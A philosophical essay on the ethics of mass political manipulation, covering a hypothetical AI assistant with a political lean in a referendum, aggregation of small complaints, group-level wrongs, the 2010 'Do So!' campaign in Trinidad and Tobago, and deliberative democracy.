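4. But that is implausible. Ben has a much stronger complaint than people whom Anna failed to influence by a method that was never likely to work.
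5. So the assumption is false, and Anna wrongs Carla less seriously than Ben.

Anna did as much damage to Carla's autonomy as to Ben's, so Benn and Lazar attribute the difference to disrespect, which they think is greater when the manipulator expects to succeed.

The argument is valid, but step 2 is open to doubt. Anna interfered with Carla's autonomy but failed to interfere with that of the other 24. If the damage to autonomy is a large part of the wrong, Carla has a much stronger complaint than they do, and step 2 is false. To keep step 2, Benn and Lazar have to treat manipulation as mostly a matter of disrespect, which seems questionable in Carla's case because her vote did change. Similarly, if a burglar tries every front door in a street and finds one unlocked, the family he robs has lost as much as if he had come with a key, and has a much stronger complaint than the neighbours do.

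The claim about disrespect is plausible for some cases. Someone who uses a method that is almost certain to work largely takes the decision away from the other person, while a method that is unlikely to work leaves the decision mostly to them. But a manipulator's chances also depend on his skill and on how stubborn his targets are, which have little to do with respect, and an incompetent manipulator may despise his targets more than a skilful one does.

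The company can also be quite confident that about 25,000 people will switch. It is unsure only about which ones, and it does not care. Suppose a shopkeeper poisons one bottle of lemonade in every hundred. Each customer will probably be fine, but it is hard to believe that the one who dies has a weaker complaint than if the shopkeeper had chosen her by name. Benn and Lazar could reply that a death is so terrible that a difference in disrespect hardly matters in comparison, whereas a changed vote is minor enough for the difference to count.

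Even if the argument about disrespect is right, the total may still be large. If an attempt with a 1% chance of success is a hundredth as disrespectful as one that is certain to succeed, 2.5 million such attempts involve as much disrespect as 25,000 certain ones. The argument implies that each person's complaint is smaller, but it gives no reason against adding the complaints together.

Benn and Lazar object to stochastic manipulation partly because it exploits weaknesses in how groups make decisions, especially people's failure to coordinate. For example, shoppers who choose products with Amazon's Prime badge may each benefit, while their purchases together help drive Amazon's competitors out of business. Their main objection is that stochastic manipulation gives a few people power over whole populations. This would explain how it could be seriously wrong even when no user has much to complain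 about. But since Benn and Lazar deny that individuals have claims to a particular distribution of power, they cannot simply treat each voter as seriously wronged.

### Complaints too small to count

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician called Jones who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. Scanlon thinks it should do so, however large the audience is. Each viewer loses only a few minutes of football, and nobody suffers the audience's total loss.

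A strict version of this idea is the Principle of Nonaggregation, which *Don't Count on Taurek* quotes from Michael Otsuka, a critic of the principle. According to the principle, duties to help people depend on individuals' claims taken one by one, never on their sum. Its defenders sometimes appeal to the "separateness of persons", the thought that adding up different people's losses treats them as parts of one big person. If the same is true of complaints about manipulation, the adding-up claim fails, because the trivial complaints that 2.5 million people have against the company do not combine into a bigger one.

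Most people are less strict. Voorhoeve (2014) observes in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* that many would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. He defends a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims to account for both judgments. As Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* explains it, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it, and we should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims. Tomlin argues that views of this kind are inconsistent, but Mann defends them in *The relevance view*.

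Limited aggregation offers the company less protection than it may seem to, because it excludes small claims only when they compete with bigger ones. Even if a million headaches don't count against a life, they still count against another headache. If the company could remove the lean with a few days of engineering work, nobody would have a serious claim against its doing so, and the users' small claims could be added together. But if the company could remove the lean only by shutting down a service that some people rely on to manage a dangerous illness, the claims about slanted answers would not count, no matter how many there were.

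The principle is also difficult to apply here because Voorhoeve's claims are about well-being. A voter who is no worse off for having been manipulated may not have a claim of this sort, though the company may still have wronged her. And because the principle is a guide to what to do, someone could use it to show that the company ought to remove the lean without showing that it did anything very bad by leaving it in.

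People other than the users can also have a complaint. If the country joins the customs union because of the assistant's lean, a sheep farmer may lose her farm to cheap imports, even if she has never used the assistant. Her loss is serious on its own. But losing out from a vote does not by itself mean she was wronged, just as a baker is not wronged when a better bakery opens next door. She would have to show that the company owed it to her not to influence other voters in this way. Car workers who get jobs because of the customs union may be glad of that influence. Unless the vote is extremely close, the farmer will probably never find out whether the lean decided it.

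Another reply is that the size of each person's loss is the wrong measure. Suppose the company had not slanted its assistant's answers but had slipped 50,000 forged ballots into the count. The gap would change by the same amount. Each genuine vote would lose about half a percent of its weight, but nobody would call the fraud trivial for that reason. A natural explanation is that each citizen is entitled to an equal say, and the company has taken 50,000 times as much as anyone else. Slanted answers are much easier to defend than forged ballots, because the assistant's users cast their own votes after hearing true arguments, and newspapers change votes all the time without committing fraud. But the forged ballots show that a political wrong can be serious even when each person's loss is small.

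### Where the verdicts differ

How serious the company's conduct looks depends partly on how close the vote is and whether joining is a good idea. In the table's cases, everyone knows in advance whether the vote will be a landslide, and the company could easily remove the lean.

| Approach | Joining is bad, close vote | Joining is bad, landslide | Joining is good, close vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effects (Kagan) | Serious | No harm through the result | The lean does good |
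| Adding up users' complaints | Serious | Just as serious | Just as serious |
| Complaints one by one (Scanlon) | Minor for users, perhaps serious for the farmer | Minor | Minor for users, perhaps serious for the farmer |
| Limited aggregation (Voorhoeve) | Remove the lean | Remove the lean | Perhaps keep it, for those who gain |
| Concentrated power (Benn and Lazar) | Serious | Serious | Serious |

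In the landslide, Nefsky would agree with Kagan about the result, because slanted answers cannot help bring about something that is already settled. Any remaining objection must be to how the company treated its users, or to its having the power to influence so many of them.

When joining is a good idea, Kagan's approach suggests that the company did the country a favour, which will bother most democrats. A defender of the approach could reply that a company that gets away with a helpful lean may use a harmful one next time, and that this risk should count too. But she would then object to the company's power only because of what the company might do with it, whereas Benn and Lazar would object even if the company never used it badly.

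## Whether a people can be wronged as a group

If the company in the customs-union example wronged the demos itself, the whole complaint belongs to one victim, and nobody has to add up millions of trivial ones. But "the people" may be just a convenient phrase for ten million separate persons, in which case it is not obvious that there is a group to be wronged.

### A football club and its players

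In *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Group Agents*, Aylsworth and Castro use two examples to explain group-level harm, which is harm that nobody can fully describe without mentioning the group. When someone embezzles from a pension fund, the pensioners lose money as a group only in the sense that each gets a smaller payment. But when a bus hits Manchester United's star player, the club suffers as well as the player, because it is now less likely to win a cup that no player could win alone.

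The philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguishes harming people because they belong to a group from harming the group itself. Suppose a bank refuses a man a mortgage because he is Black. Hausman calls this a "group-mediated" harm. The man suffers because of his group, but he alone is denied the loan, and Black Americans do not collectively hold an interest in it. A football club is a structured group, organised so that its members can pursue aims together, and it can itself be harmed. Even then, not every injury to a member harms the group. A baseball team that can replace its weakest players with equally good ones is not harmed when one of them gets hurt.

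Kwame Anthony Appiah makes a similar distinction between rights. An American's right to vote for president is a *membership right*, which she holds as a citizen and exercises by herself. A democratic state's right to self-determination is a *collective right*, because no citizen could exercise it alone. The customs-union company did not take away anyone's vote, so if it violated a political right of either kind, it was more likely the collective one.

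A group can be harmed without being wronged, as Manchester United would be if Liverpool signed its best player. Aylsworth and Castro think that undermining another country's democratic election does wrong its people as a group, because outsiders have a duty to respect a democracy's capacity to govern itself. They admit that this duty would be hard to justify fully, and mostly rely on how widely people accept it.

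### States and electorates

Aylsworth and Castro hold that a group can suffer such harm because it is an agent. By the minimum conditions they take from Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent represents how things are in some way, has some motivation, and can act on its surroundings accordingly. A group can meet these conditions without having a mysterious group mind. A university department can conclude at a meeting that it needs another lecturer. An orchestra can intend to play Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, though a flautist cannot play it by herself.

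A state easily meets the conditions because it has statisticians, a legislature and an army. An electorate is a more doubtful case. It can act, since its votes remove governments, but it seldom chooses the question it votes on and has no procedure for noticing that its answers conflict. Suppose three equal blocs of voters consider whether to cut taxes, keep public spending as it is and avoid new borrowing, when only two of the three are possible. One bloc would accept borrowing, another would cut spending, and the last would leave taxes alone. Every voter is consistent, yet two-thirds of the electorate support each policy. Nothing requires the electorate to resolve this conflict, whereas a finance ministry would have to do so before it could write a budget.

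Perhaps an electorate is better understood as part of an agent, as eyes are part of a person. Aylsworth and Castro imagine a spy who feeds an army false information so that it attacks the wrong targets, and they compare her to Iago. Someone who slants what voters hear could similarly be interfering with the state's decisions.

But this makes the state the victim, which is awkward when the state is also the manipulator. If a government slants the news to stay in power, its citizens should have a complaint against the state. The claim that a people can be wronged as a group therefore requires a people distinct from the state, and it is doubtful that such a people counts as an agent.

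### Manipulating a group without manipulating its members

Pham, Rubel and Castro (2022), in *Social media, emergent manipulation, and political legitimacy*, argue that someone can manipulate a group without doing much to anyone in it. They adapt their definition from Michael Klenk, who thinks that manipulators are careless about other people's reasons. On their version, someone aims to manipulate a group when

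1. he aims to get the group to do something by using some tactic, and
2. he disregards whether the tactic reveals reasons the group has for doing it.

This is broader than the working definition used here. It would count a politician as manipulative if she won votes with sound environmental arguments she did not care about, and it would probably also count much ordinary campaigning as manipulation.

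Manipulation of a group is *emergent* if it also has three features. It is holistic, meaning it does not reduce to the manipulation of individuals. It is multiply realisable, meaning it does not depend on which members it affects. It involves powers or regularities that exist only at the group level, such as the mobilisation of a social movement.

The customs-union assistant's influence is multiply realisable, because any 25,000 switched votes would have the same effect, but that does not make it holistic. An insurer's losses for the year can be the same whichever houses burn down, and they are still just the sum of the losses from each fire. Group-level powers do not show that emergent manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong either, since an electorate can choose a government and a single voter cannot, whether or not anybody has manipulated them. If it is a distinct kind of wrong, that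 must be because its influence is holistic.

Pham and colleagues describe two types of manipulation. They think the first, stochastic manipulation, works better when people already half believe the message. In the second, fragmented manipulation, people get the message from a local source they trust, such as an influencer, who may not know where it came from. The message looks like the work of a genuine movement, but a central group with a hidden agenda produced it. A campaign can combine both types, as they think the Russian Internet Research Agency's did in 2016.

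Pham and colleagues base their argument for holism on alienation. According to John Christman, a person is not alienated from a decision if, on adequate reflection, she could accept it as part of her own life story. They think groups can fail this test too. They imagine an assembly whose members all want some public good, such as a clinic, but have heard vague rumours about free-riders. Suppose that 90 of the 100 members have to contribute. All 100 would do so if they expected enough others to, but because of the rumours each expects only 60 to contribute. So each sensibly refuses, and no one can improve matters by changing her mind alone. The members are rational and well-meaning, but because this is not common knowledge among them, the assembly cannot carry out a plan that it unanimously supports.

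The example shows that a group can fail even when its members reason well. It does not quite show that a group can be alienated when its members are not, because every member of this assembly wanted the clinic and regrets not having it. And if someone planted the rumours, that person misled each member individually.

Abstention is a better example. A person who stays at home on election day may correctly think that her vote would have changed nothing. But if a hundred thousand people like her stay at home, the party they like least may win as a result. It is much harder to see how they could accept what they did together, even if each can accept her own choice. Pham and colleagues believe that something like this happened in Trinidad and Tobago in 2010.

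### "Do So!"

Elections in Trinidad and Tobago tend to follow ethnic lines. Afro-Trinidadians have mostly supported the People's National Movement (PNM) and Indo-Trinidadians the United National Congress (UNC). On 15 March 2010 the PNM prime minister, Patrick Manning, was meeting voters when Percy Villafana, aged 81, crossed his arms in the air to keep Manning out of his yard. Manning went in anyway. *Voting with 'the Villafana' in the 2010 Trinidad and Tobago General Election* (Hosein, 2010) describes how the gesture spread at a time when many people were angry about corruption and extravagant public spending. Villafana soon had 5,000 fans on Facebook. Dancers crossed their arms on stage at UNC rallies, and less than a month before the election thousands of posters appeared with crossed arms and the words "Do so!"

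Hosein, a lecturer at the University of the West Indies, was writing before the vote and saw all this as opposition to Manning. People waved the posters at rallies for his opponents, and she does not mention anyone taking them as advice to stay home. She thought no highly paid or foreign strategist could have come up with the gesture.

Foreign strategists had in fact taken it up. Delić and Bassant report in *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed "Election Engineering" Campaign in Trinidad* that the British firm SCL, later the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, designed a "Do So!" campaign of posters, graffiti and music videos. Sven Hughes, then SCL's head of elections, told them that he had drawn the artwork in his hotel room and that Jack Warner, a FIFA vice-president and UNC member of parliament, had agreed to pay. Emails from Warner's lawyer list marginal constituencies for SCL to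 concentrate on and mention payments of $62,000 and $15,000. Warner has denied being involved. SCL hoped the campaign would win it a contract worth millions from the UNC. But by Hughes's account, the party's leader, Kamla Persad-Bissessar, disliked his colleague Alexander Nix's long slide presentation, and the meeting ended in a shouting match.

The story that the campaign was meant to stop people voting comes mainly from Nix, who went on to run Cambridge Analytica. In 2016 an employee recorded him pitching to potential clients, and openDemocracy's *'They were planning on stealing the election'* prints much of what he said. He said SCL had set out to "increase apathy" among all young people, knowing that young Afro-Trinidadians would then stay at home while young Indo-Trinidadians would obey their parents and vote. He claimed that this opened a turnout gap of about 40% among 18- to 35-year-olds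 and "swung the election by about 6%", which was all his side needed. When openDemocracy asked him about it, he replied that the campaign was a protest against corruption and that his companies had never suppressed votes.

Some evidence supports Nix's account of the aim. Delić and Bassant obtained a polling report, made by SCL for the UNC, that describes the campaign as focused on Afro-Trinidadian voters. Hughes denies that the campaign targeted anyone by race.

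The public figures give little support to the claims about the campaign's effect. The 40%, the 6% and the idea that "Do So!" decided the election all come from the company's own sales talk. The UNC's alliance, the People's Partnership, won 59.8% of the vote to the PNM's 39.5%, and 29 seats to 12, according to Political Database of the Americas' *Trinidad and Tobago* (2010). Even if the campaign had moved six points of the vote from the PNM to the Partnership, the Partnership would have won without it by about eight points. To reverse the popular vote by abstention alone, "Do So!" would have had to keep roughly 147,000 PNM supporters at home, more than half as many as voted for the party. Seats depend on local results, so a campaign in marginal constituencies could matter more than these totals suggest, but the PNM was nine seats short of a majority.

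Turnout rose from 66.0% in 2007 to 69.9% in 2010, according to IFES's *Republic of Trinidad and Tobago*. It could still have fallen among young Afro-Trinidadians, because the figures are not broken down by age or ethnicity. The result also has a more ordinary explanation. In 2007 the PNM won 299,813 votes, while two rival opposition parties won 194,425 and 148,041, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. The opposition therefore already had more votes than the government, and in 2010 it ran together against an unpopular prime minister.

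Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the effectiveness of such campaigns is unclear, but part of their argument does not depend on it. They define emergent manipulation by the manipulator's aim, so a failed campaign can still be an attempt at it. "Do So!" also fits their description of the fragmented type, since SCL secretly amplified a movement that Villafana had started by accident. Alienation does depend on the campaign's effect, because a group can be alienated only from something it did. Young Afro-Trinidadians have no collective abstention to regret if they did not stay home in unusual numbers.

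Young Afro-Trinidadian voters are also hard to treat as the victim because they have no organisation, leaders or way of deciding anything together, so by Aylsworth and Castro's test they are not a structured group. (Castro helped to write both works.) They are more like the Black mortgage applicant. If SCL targeted people for their ethnicity and tried to talk them out of voting, it wronged them as individuals who each had a right to vote, even if it never knew their names. A group-level wrong would have to be a wrong to the whole electorate of Trinidad and Tobago, which raises the doubts about agency again.

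### The individualist objection

Many philosophers think that only persons can be wronged. Jan Narveson argues that the supposed rights of groups reduce to the rights of individuals. James Sterba argues that we owe compensation to people as individuals, even when we owe it to many people. Thomas Pogge holds that the ultimate units of moral concern are human beings, rather than families, tribes or states.

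This position is attractive because "the nation" can be said to suffer without anyone feeling anything, and because governments have often used the nation's supposed interests to excuse mistreating its people. If the customs-union company gave no citizen grounds for complaint, it is hard to believe the demos could still have a grievance.

Aylsworth and Castro prefer to think that some groups have moral status, but they argue that individualists can condemn the same acts. Even if Manchester United does not matter in itself, its ability to win matters to its players and fans. Similarly, citizens have an interest in their democracy working properly, and someone who undermines it wrongs *them*. The group does not have to be the victim, although we cannot explain what the citizens lost without mentioning the group.

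A shared interest does not have to be divided among the people who share it, so this need not bring back the trivial complaints, with each of ten million citizens holding a ten-millionth of the interest. If someone poisons a village lake, each swimmer loses the use of the whole lake, however many other swimmers there are. Collective self-government may be like that. The strength of a citizen's complaint would then depend on how much one slanted referendum damages self-government and how much self-government is worth to her, not on the size of the population.

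An individual citizen's complaint may still be modest, because one slanted referendum does not corrupt the whole democratic process, and some citizens never take part in it. Individualists also have to answer Benn and Lazar, who deny that anyone can demand a particular cumulative outcome simply as an individual. They could reply that a citizen is demanding only that her country leave the decision to its citizens, whatever the result. This is closer to demanding an equal vote than to demanding a particular outcome.

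### Citizens as joint authors

*The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, by Lovett and Zuehl, explains more precisely what each citizen might lose. Lovett and Zuehl think governing ourselves is valuable in the same way as choosing our own careers or partners, because it makes us authors of our lives. On their view, citizens are joint authors of what their state does when it carries out an intention they share. They do not think "The People" is a group agent whose freedom matters, because such an agent would have a will distinct from its members' wills, and it is hard to see why its autonomy would be good for them.

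Suppose Anna and Ben paint their kitchen blue. They share an intention to paint it if each aims for them to do it together, their plans fit (she does the walls, he does the ceiling), and each is willing to do their part if the other does. The result has two authors, although neither controls all of it. Lovett and Zuehl suggest that Americans who voted for Franklin Roosevelt in order to bring in social security together could likewise be joint authors of the law that followed, even though no single vote decided the outcome.

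Authors need intentions of their own. Lovett and Zuehl hold that people manipulated into their convictions are badly placed to be authors, and that a democracy loses part of its value when such manipulation is widespread. In *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, Lovett argues that equality alone cannot explain why it matters that political elites shape citizens' opinions. If everybody were equally easy to lead, citizens would still be each other's equals, but they would not be governing themselves very well.

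The theory's implications are less clear when few people change their minds. Suppose the customs union wins by 5,010,000 votes to 4,990,000, and 25,000 of the winning votes are due to the assistant's lean. Without that lean, joining would have lost. But the other 4,985,000 people who voted to join had their own reasons, and their votes contributed to the result. Lovett and Zuehl say that a vote can contribute to a result even if the result would have been the same without it. So these voters seem to be joint authors of the decision, even though they would have lost without the company's help, and the theory implies that rather little is wrong.

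Lovett and Zuehl could reply that the company has spoiled the connection between what people intended and what happened. They allow that if a third party constantly arranges the world so that people's shared intentions come true, the people may not be expressing those intentions. It is hard to say whether one slanted referendum is similar enough to that case, and they concede that a "deviant" connection is difficult to define.

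Lovett and Zuehl are more definite about a case in which nobody interferes. A country elects a right-wing party, but a foreign power would have staged a coup and installed that party if the Communists had won. They think this impairs the voters' authorship because the voters had no real alternative. By the same reasoning, a company would impair it, even in a landslide, if it was ready to keep increasing the lean until joining won, but not if it had a fixed lean and left the rest to the voters.

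### Complaint, consent and repair

Those who think manipulation wrongs the people as a group will often condemn the same conduct as those who think it wrongs each citizen. Both can also accept complaints from people who never used the assistant, including those who are glad about the result.

The group claim raises the question of who speaks for the group. Delić and Bassant report that in 2018 Stuart Young, a government minister in Trinidad and Tobago, called on the UNC to disclose what SCL had done for it and who had paid. After a Netflix documentary brought Nix's recording to a wide audience in 2019, the government wanted the whistleblower Christopher Wylie to testify before a parliamentary committee, according to Global Voices. The PNM, which was back in power by then, may have been speaking for the people, but it was also the party the campaign had worked against.

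Consent separates the two views more clearly. If every user knowingly accepted slanted answers in return for a free service, that might remove the users' own complaints, but they could not waive what the company owes to everyone else. If each citizen has a separate claim to an undistorted referendum, the company would need permission from all of them, and any one voter could refuse. If the claim belongs to the demos, a majority could waive it by an ordinary democratic decision, just as it could decide to join the customs union despite the votes against. Forgiveness would work the same way. On the group view, though, a parliament that owed its majority to the assistant would lack the standing to forgive the company on the people's behalf.

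Sending each user a small payment would do nothing for people who never used the assistant, and it would leave the result of the vote unchanged. Publishing the slanted answers or holding the vote again would come closer to giving back what the company took. Individualists can also support these remedies, since restoring the institution is the obvious way to restore each citizen's interest in it.

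The two views also differ about people who became citizens after the manipulation. A Trinidadian born in 2011 was not a citizen when SCL put up its posters, so an individualist would struggle to say that the firm wronged her. If the people of Trinidad and Tobago are a lasting body, and the firm wronged that body, she is part of the victim and can still ask for an account of what happened. An individualist could reply that she has her own reasons for wanting to know how outsiders have tried to sway her country's elections. Those reasons would give her a claim to information, but not to an apology.

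## What public deliberation needs and how mass manipulation damages it

Deliberative democrats think the losing side in a referendum has reason to accept the result only if both sides could first argue the question as equals. On this view, the customs-union company can damage self-government even if it does not change the outcome, because the result gets part of its authority from the discussion the company interfered with.

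### Cohen's ideal procedure

Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) is one of the most influential statements of this view. In his definition, quoted in Peter's *Deliberative democracy*, citizens justify the terms of their association "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Cohen makes this more precise by describing an ideal procedure with four features, and mass manipulation can damage each of them.

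Deliberation should be free, meaning that nothing binds the participants except the results of their own discussion. It is not free if a company has already chosen the result and will keep slanting its assistant further toward joining until the polls show that joining will win.

Deliberation should also be reasoned, meaning that people accept or reject a proposal because of the reasons others give. Even a mild, fixed lean in how a system presents arguments violates this, since some users respond to the order and vividness of the arguments rather than to the reasons.

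Equality in public deliberation has a formal part, that everyone may make proposals, criticise them and vote, and a substantive part, that nobody's wealth or power affects their chance to contribute. A donor who buys enough advertising to show a frightening image to every undecided voter violates substantive equality but not formal equality.

Finally, the participants should aim at consensus by looking for reasons that could persuade everyone, although they may have to settle for a majority vote. A campaign fails to do this when it tells farmers that the customs union will keep food prices up and tells shoppers that it will bring them down.

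Cohen expects deliberation to change what people want, as well as their beliefs about how to get it. He would object to the assistant if its users changed their minds for reasons that they and their opponents could not examine, but not merely because their preferences changed.

### Habermas and the public sphere

Cohen's procedure sounds like a well-run committee meeting, which is impossible with ten million people. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas studied how a whole country might do something similar through its *public sphere*, the newspapers, broadcasters, meetings and now websites where citizens learn about and debate public issues. His *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022) updates his 1962 book on the subject for digital media.

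Habermas thinks democratic decisions are legitimate because they combine two conditions that are unlikely to occur together. Inclusion gives everyone affected an equal part in the decision, and deliberation makes the decision depend on an earlier discussion of the relevant topics, information and arguments. In his view, only parliaments, courts and other state bodies can come close to meeting both. The wider public has a more limited job, which is to produce competing opinions for voters to choose between. He expects conflict in this process, since people who believe they are right will argue harder, and they can learn from each other only if they are free to say no.

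Journalists used to sort and check most of what reached the public. Platforms let everybody publish without that filter. Habermas compares this to printing, which made everyone a potential reader long before most people could read. He suspects that many users have not yet learned to be authors, and that some now see the national debate as just another circle of like-minded people, no more open to everyone than their own. In Germany, the reach of printed newspapers and magazines fell from 60% in 2005 to 22% in 2020, and from 40% to 6% among people aged 14 to 29. These figures don't measure how well people reason about what they read, and Habermas admits that the data to test his suspicion do not yet exist.

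Campaigns that spread false stories while denouncing the "lying press" attack inclusion most directly. The stories deceive some people, but the attack on the press may do more damage because it removes a shared way to find out which stories are false. Habermas worries less about the amount of fake news than about a public that can no longer recognise it. Deliberation also suffers in a more ordinary way when invented controversies take attention away from real issues.

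An AI assistant does not fit neatly into either of his categories. Like a newspaper, it selects and edits. But a newspaper's readers can all see the same front page and complain to the editor about it, while an assistant can select and edit differently for each user.

### What each citizen should be able to do

Habermas describes the system as a whole, while Cohen and Fung, in *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*, list five rights and opportunities it should give each citizen. Most kinds of mass manipulation damage at least one of these rights and opportunities.

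| What each citizen should have | What damages it |
|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and association | Mainly censorship, though organised abuse that frightens people into silence has a similar effect |
| A good and equal chance to reach a public audience | Crowds of fake accounts that drown out real people |
| Good and equal access to reliable information | Plausible falsehoods in large numbers |
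| A good and equal chance to hear a wide range of views | A feed or assistant that keeps one side in the background |
| A good and equal chance to find common cause with others | Fake movements, and rumours that nobody else will join a real one |

In the assembly that wanted a clinic, all members could speak and vote, but the rumours about free-riders took away the last of these opportunities.

Cohen and Fung (2023) think that citizens need to care about the truth and the common good, and be willing to justify their views to people who disagree. In *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere*, they argue that digital media will fulfil their democratic potential only if their users take more responsibility for how the discussion goes. It is reasonable to ask this of someone who shares a false story without checking it, but harder to ask it of someone whose assistant gives her true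 information in an order that favours one side, since she may have no way of noticing.

### Claims that nobody can answer

Suppose the assistant remembers its users. It tells a sheep farmer that the customs union pays generous farm subsidies, and it tells a shopper in the capital that food will get cheaper. Both statements are true, but the union plans to cut the subsidies next year. If a minister had mentioned the subsidies on television, the farmers' association would have pointed out the planned cut the same evening, but the association can't reply to a private conversation it doesn't know about.

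Public argument corrects mistakes because some of the people who hear a claim want to refute it. A manipulator who speaks to each voter separately can avoid those people by sending each claim only to voters who are unlikely to object. Tailoring therefore protects him even if it doesn't make his messages more persuasive, and in the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues it hardly did.

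Benn and Lazar are suspicious of tailored messages because the tailoring works partly by hiding the fact that the advertiser is telling other people something quite different. Someone who knew this might well resist the advert.

Private persuasion, such as doorstep canvassing and family arguments at dinner, is much older than the internet. Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, doubts that algorithms are unusually secretive, because he has no idea how television advertisers choose their adverts either. Campaign workers have also long kept records of whom they spoke to, so that they can remind supporters to vote and leave opponents alone. He thinks the amount of data, the precision and the speed are new, and he points out that someone could use the same precision to show people views they disagree with.

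Private political conversation is not a problem by itself, and a public sphere without it would be much worse. But dinner-table arguments come from millions of different people, and their claims tend to reach the public, where somebody answers them. The AI assistant gives 2.5 million voters one company's version of the issues. If its political slant is the same for everyone, a journalist can find it by asking the questions voters ask. If the slant varies from user to user, researchers need access to people's own accounts, as the Princeton group had for its study of ChatGPT's memory.

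This kind of damage gives another group of people a complaint. The farmers' association may never have used the assistant, but it has lost its chance to reply. Its members are asking for the chance to take part in an argument about their own livelihoods, not for a particular result. They can make that complaint even if the assistant persuaded nobody.

### Christiano on unequal citizens

Christiano is mainly concerned with political equality, the principle that citizens should have equal shares of effective power over their society. Equal votes and equal rights to speak and stand for office would secure this if everyone were fully informed. In reality, people also need *informational power*, which is the ability to find and understand information about how politics affects their interests and ideals, and to spread information to others.

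People can lack the first kind of power without anyone being at fault. Christiano borrows the economist Anthony Downs's idea that people sensibly stop gathering information once learning more would take more time and effort than it is worth, as someone looking for a flat eventually stops viewing flats. Most citizens have jobs and families and little time for politics, so they stop early and rely on other people, just as patients rely on doctors. How well this works depends on whom they can rely on.

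To show how inequality arises, Christiano imagines two equally clever groups, Employers and Employees, whose members mostly talk to others in their own group. Employers have to understand law and politics to do their jobs. They pick up what he calls free information at work, without trying to become better citizens, and exchange it with friends who have learned other things. Employees do simple work, have no union and no say in how the firm operates, and went to worse schools. They get most of their political information from whatever catches their attention on television or social media.

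The gap then widens, because people who know something about a subject are better at seeing what they do not know. An Employer who has relied on a source and learned that it was unreliable will check the next one. An Employee who has never had to compare conflicting accounts has less reason to look further and is less able to do it well.

Spreading information is expensive, so the better-off pay for most of it, and they tend to want less redistribution than poorer people do. So the people who can afford to send political messages are, on the whole, harder to fool than those who can't. Christiano fears this sorting of citizens into manipulators and manipulated.

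He calls what happens next *objective manipulation*. It has four features:

1. Someone sets off a process that changes minds by taking advantage of flaws in people's reasoning.
2. He intends this setback to their reasoning, or at least welcomes it.
3. He aims the process impersonally at many people, and it may work on only a few of them.
4. The people it works on are not responsible for having been vulnerable.

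The manipulator does not have to think about anyone in particular, as long as the message works on enough people. The same message can manipulate one person and help another. Christiano knows the literature, so he usually ignores Amazon's book recommendations or gets a mildly useful hint from them. A similar system could almost make the decision for a frightened patient who knows no medicine and has to choose a treatment quickly, especially if the system's owner wanted to sell the most expensive treatment.

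The fourth feature distinguishes objective manipulation from cases where a well-informed voter lets a rousing speech carry him away. That is bad for public debate, but it does not make him politically unequal, because he, unlike the Employees, had everything he needed to resist. Christiano argues that we cannot hold people responsible for failing to seek information they have no idea they lack, any more than we blame children for not arranging their own schooling.

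Christiano gives individuals a stronger complaint about mass manipulation than Benn and Lazar do. He thinks each citizen has a right to the conditions she needs to take part in politics effectively, based on the same interests that give her a right to take part at all. An Employee can therefore complain on her own behalf, and the small chance that one message would change her vote does not weaken her complaint. But her complaint is mostly against the society that left her without those conditions. A company that takes advantage of her position is only one of several parties at fault.

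His remedies follow from this diagnosis. Platforms could be required to show people a range of opinions, and poor neighbourhoods could have better schools. More unusually, he proposes giving workers more economic power, through democratic unions or a share in running their firms. Workers who help make decisions need to know about the law and politics that affect those decisions, so they would pick up the kind of free information that employers already get. They would also practise arguing, and their families and friends would benefit from what they learned. Unions could pay for political communication too, and the state could give citizens vouchers to spend on associations that represent them.

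Some evidence supports the proposal. Studies that Christiano cites find that union members know more about economic and workplace issues than other people in the same jobs, and that politicians' usual bias towards the wealthy disappears in districts with many union members. But people already interested in politics may be more likely to join a union, and strong unions could win over politicians without making anyone harder to manipulate. Christiano calls the whole argument "extremely speculative", because little was known about how algorithms affect political participation.

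AI assistants could help or harm the Employees in his model. An Employee can now ask detailed questions about trade law at any hour for free, which gives her something closer to the informed friends Employers have always had. But if the assistant is biased, she has fewer other sources to check it against than an Employer does. The same product could bring the two groups closer in what they know while making Employees more dependent than Employers on one company.

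### Neighbours who might be Cylons

Benn and Lazar ask readers to imagine that some of their fellow citizens might be Cylons, the robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that look exactly like humans. A central controller could reprogram the Cylons at any time, and nobody would know how many there were. It would be hard to debate in good faith with people who might be immune to argument and under an opponent's control, even if very few of them were Cylons.

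Benn and Lazar think automated influence has a similar effect. People tend to believe it works on others but not on themselves. If they think the other side has been steered, they have less reason to listen to it or to accept losing to it. This happens even when the influence does not work, as long as people believe it does. The argument, unusually, therefore does not depend on the disputed measurements of persuasion.

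The Cylon analogy exaggerates in one respect because, unlike a Cylon, a voter who has read a chatbot's slanted answer can still be reasoned with. She can listen to her neighbour, and since chatbots persuade mostly with factual claims, better facts could presumably persuade her back. Treating her as a Cylon is therefore mistaken and perhaps insulting.

Still, mistaken beliefs about opponents can do damage. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes research on the "subversion dilemma", in which people who value democracy become willing to break its rules if they fear that the other side will break them first. Partisans also overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Correcting such mistakes increased support for democratic norms. This research shows how a false belief about other citizens can partly bring about what people fear,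 though none of it was about manipulation by AI.

It is less clear who is to blame for the loss of trust. If the customs-union assistant persuades nobody, but a newspaper reports that it controls the electorate, the newspaper seems more responsible than the company. Benn and Lazar answer that often only the company could settle whether such a claim is true. They imagine that something in the water might be turning people into Cylons, and that the only private firm able to test the water keeps the results secret. People who suspect the worst are then fairly reasonable, and the firm could easily reassure them or confirm their fears.

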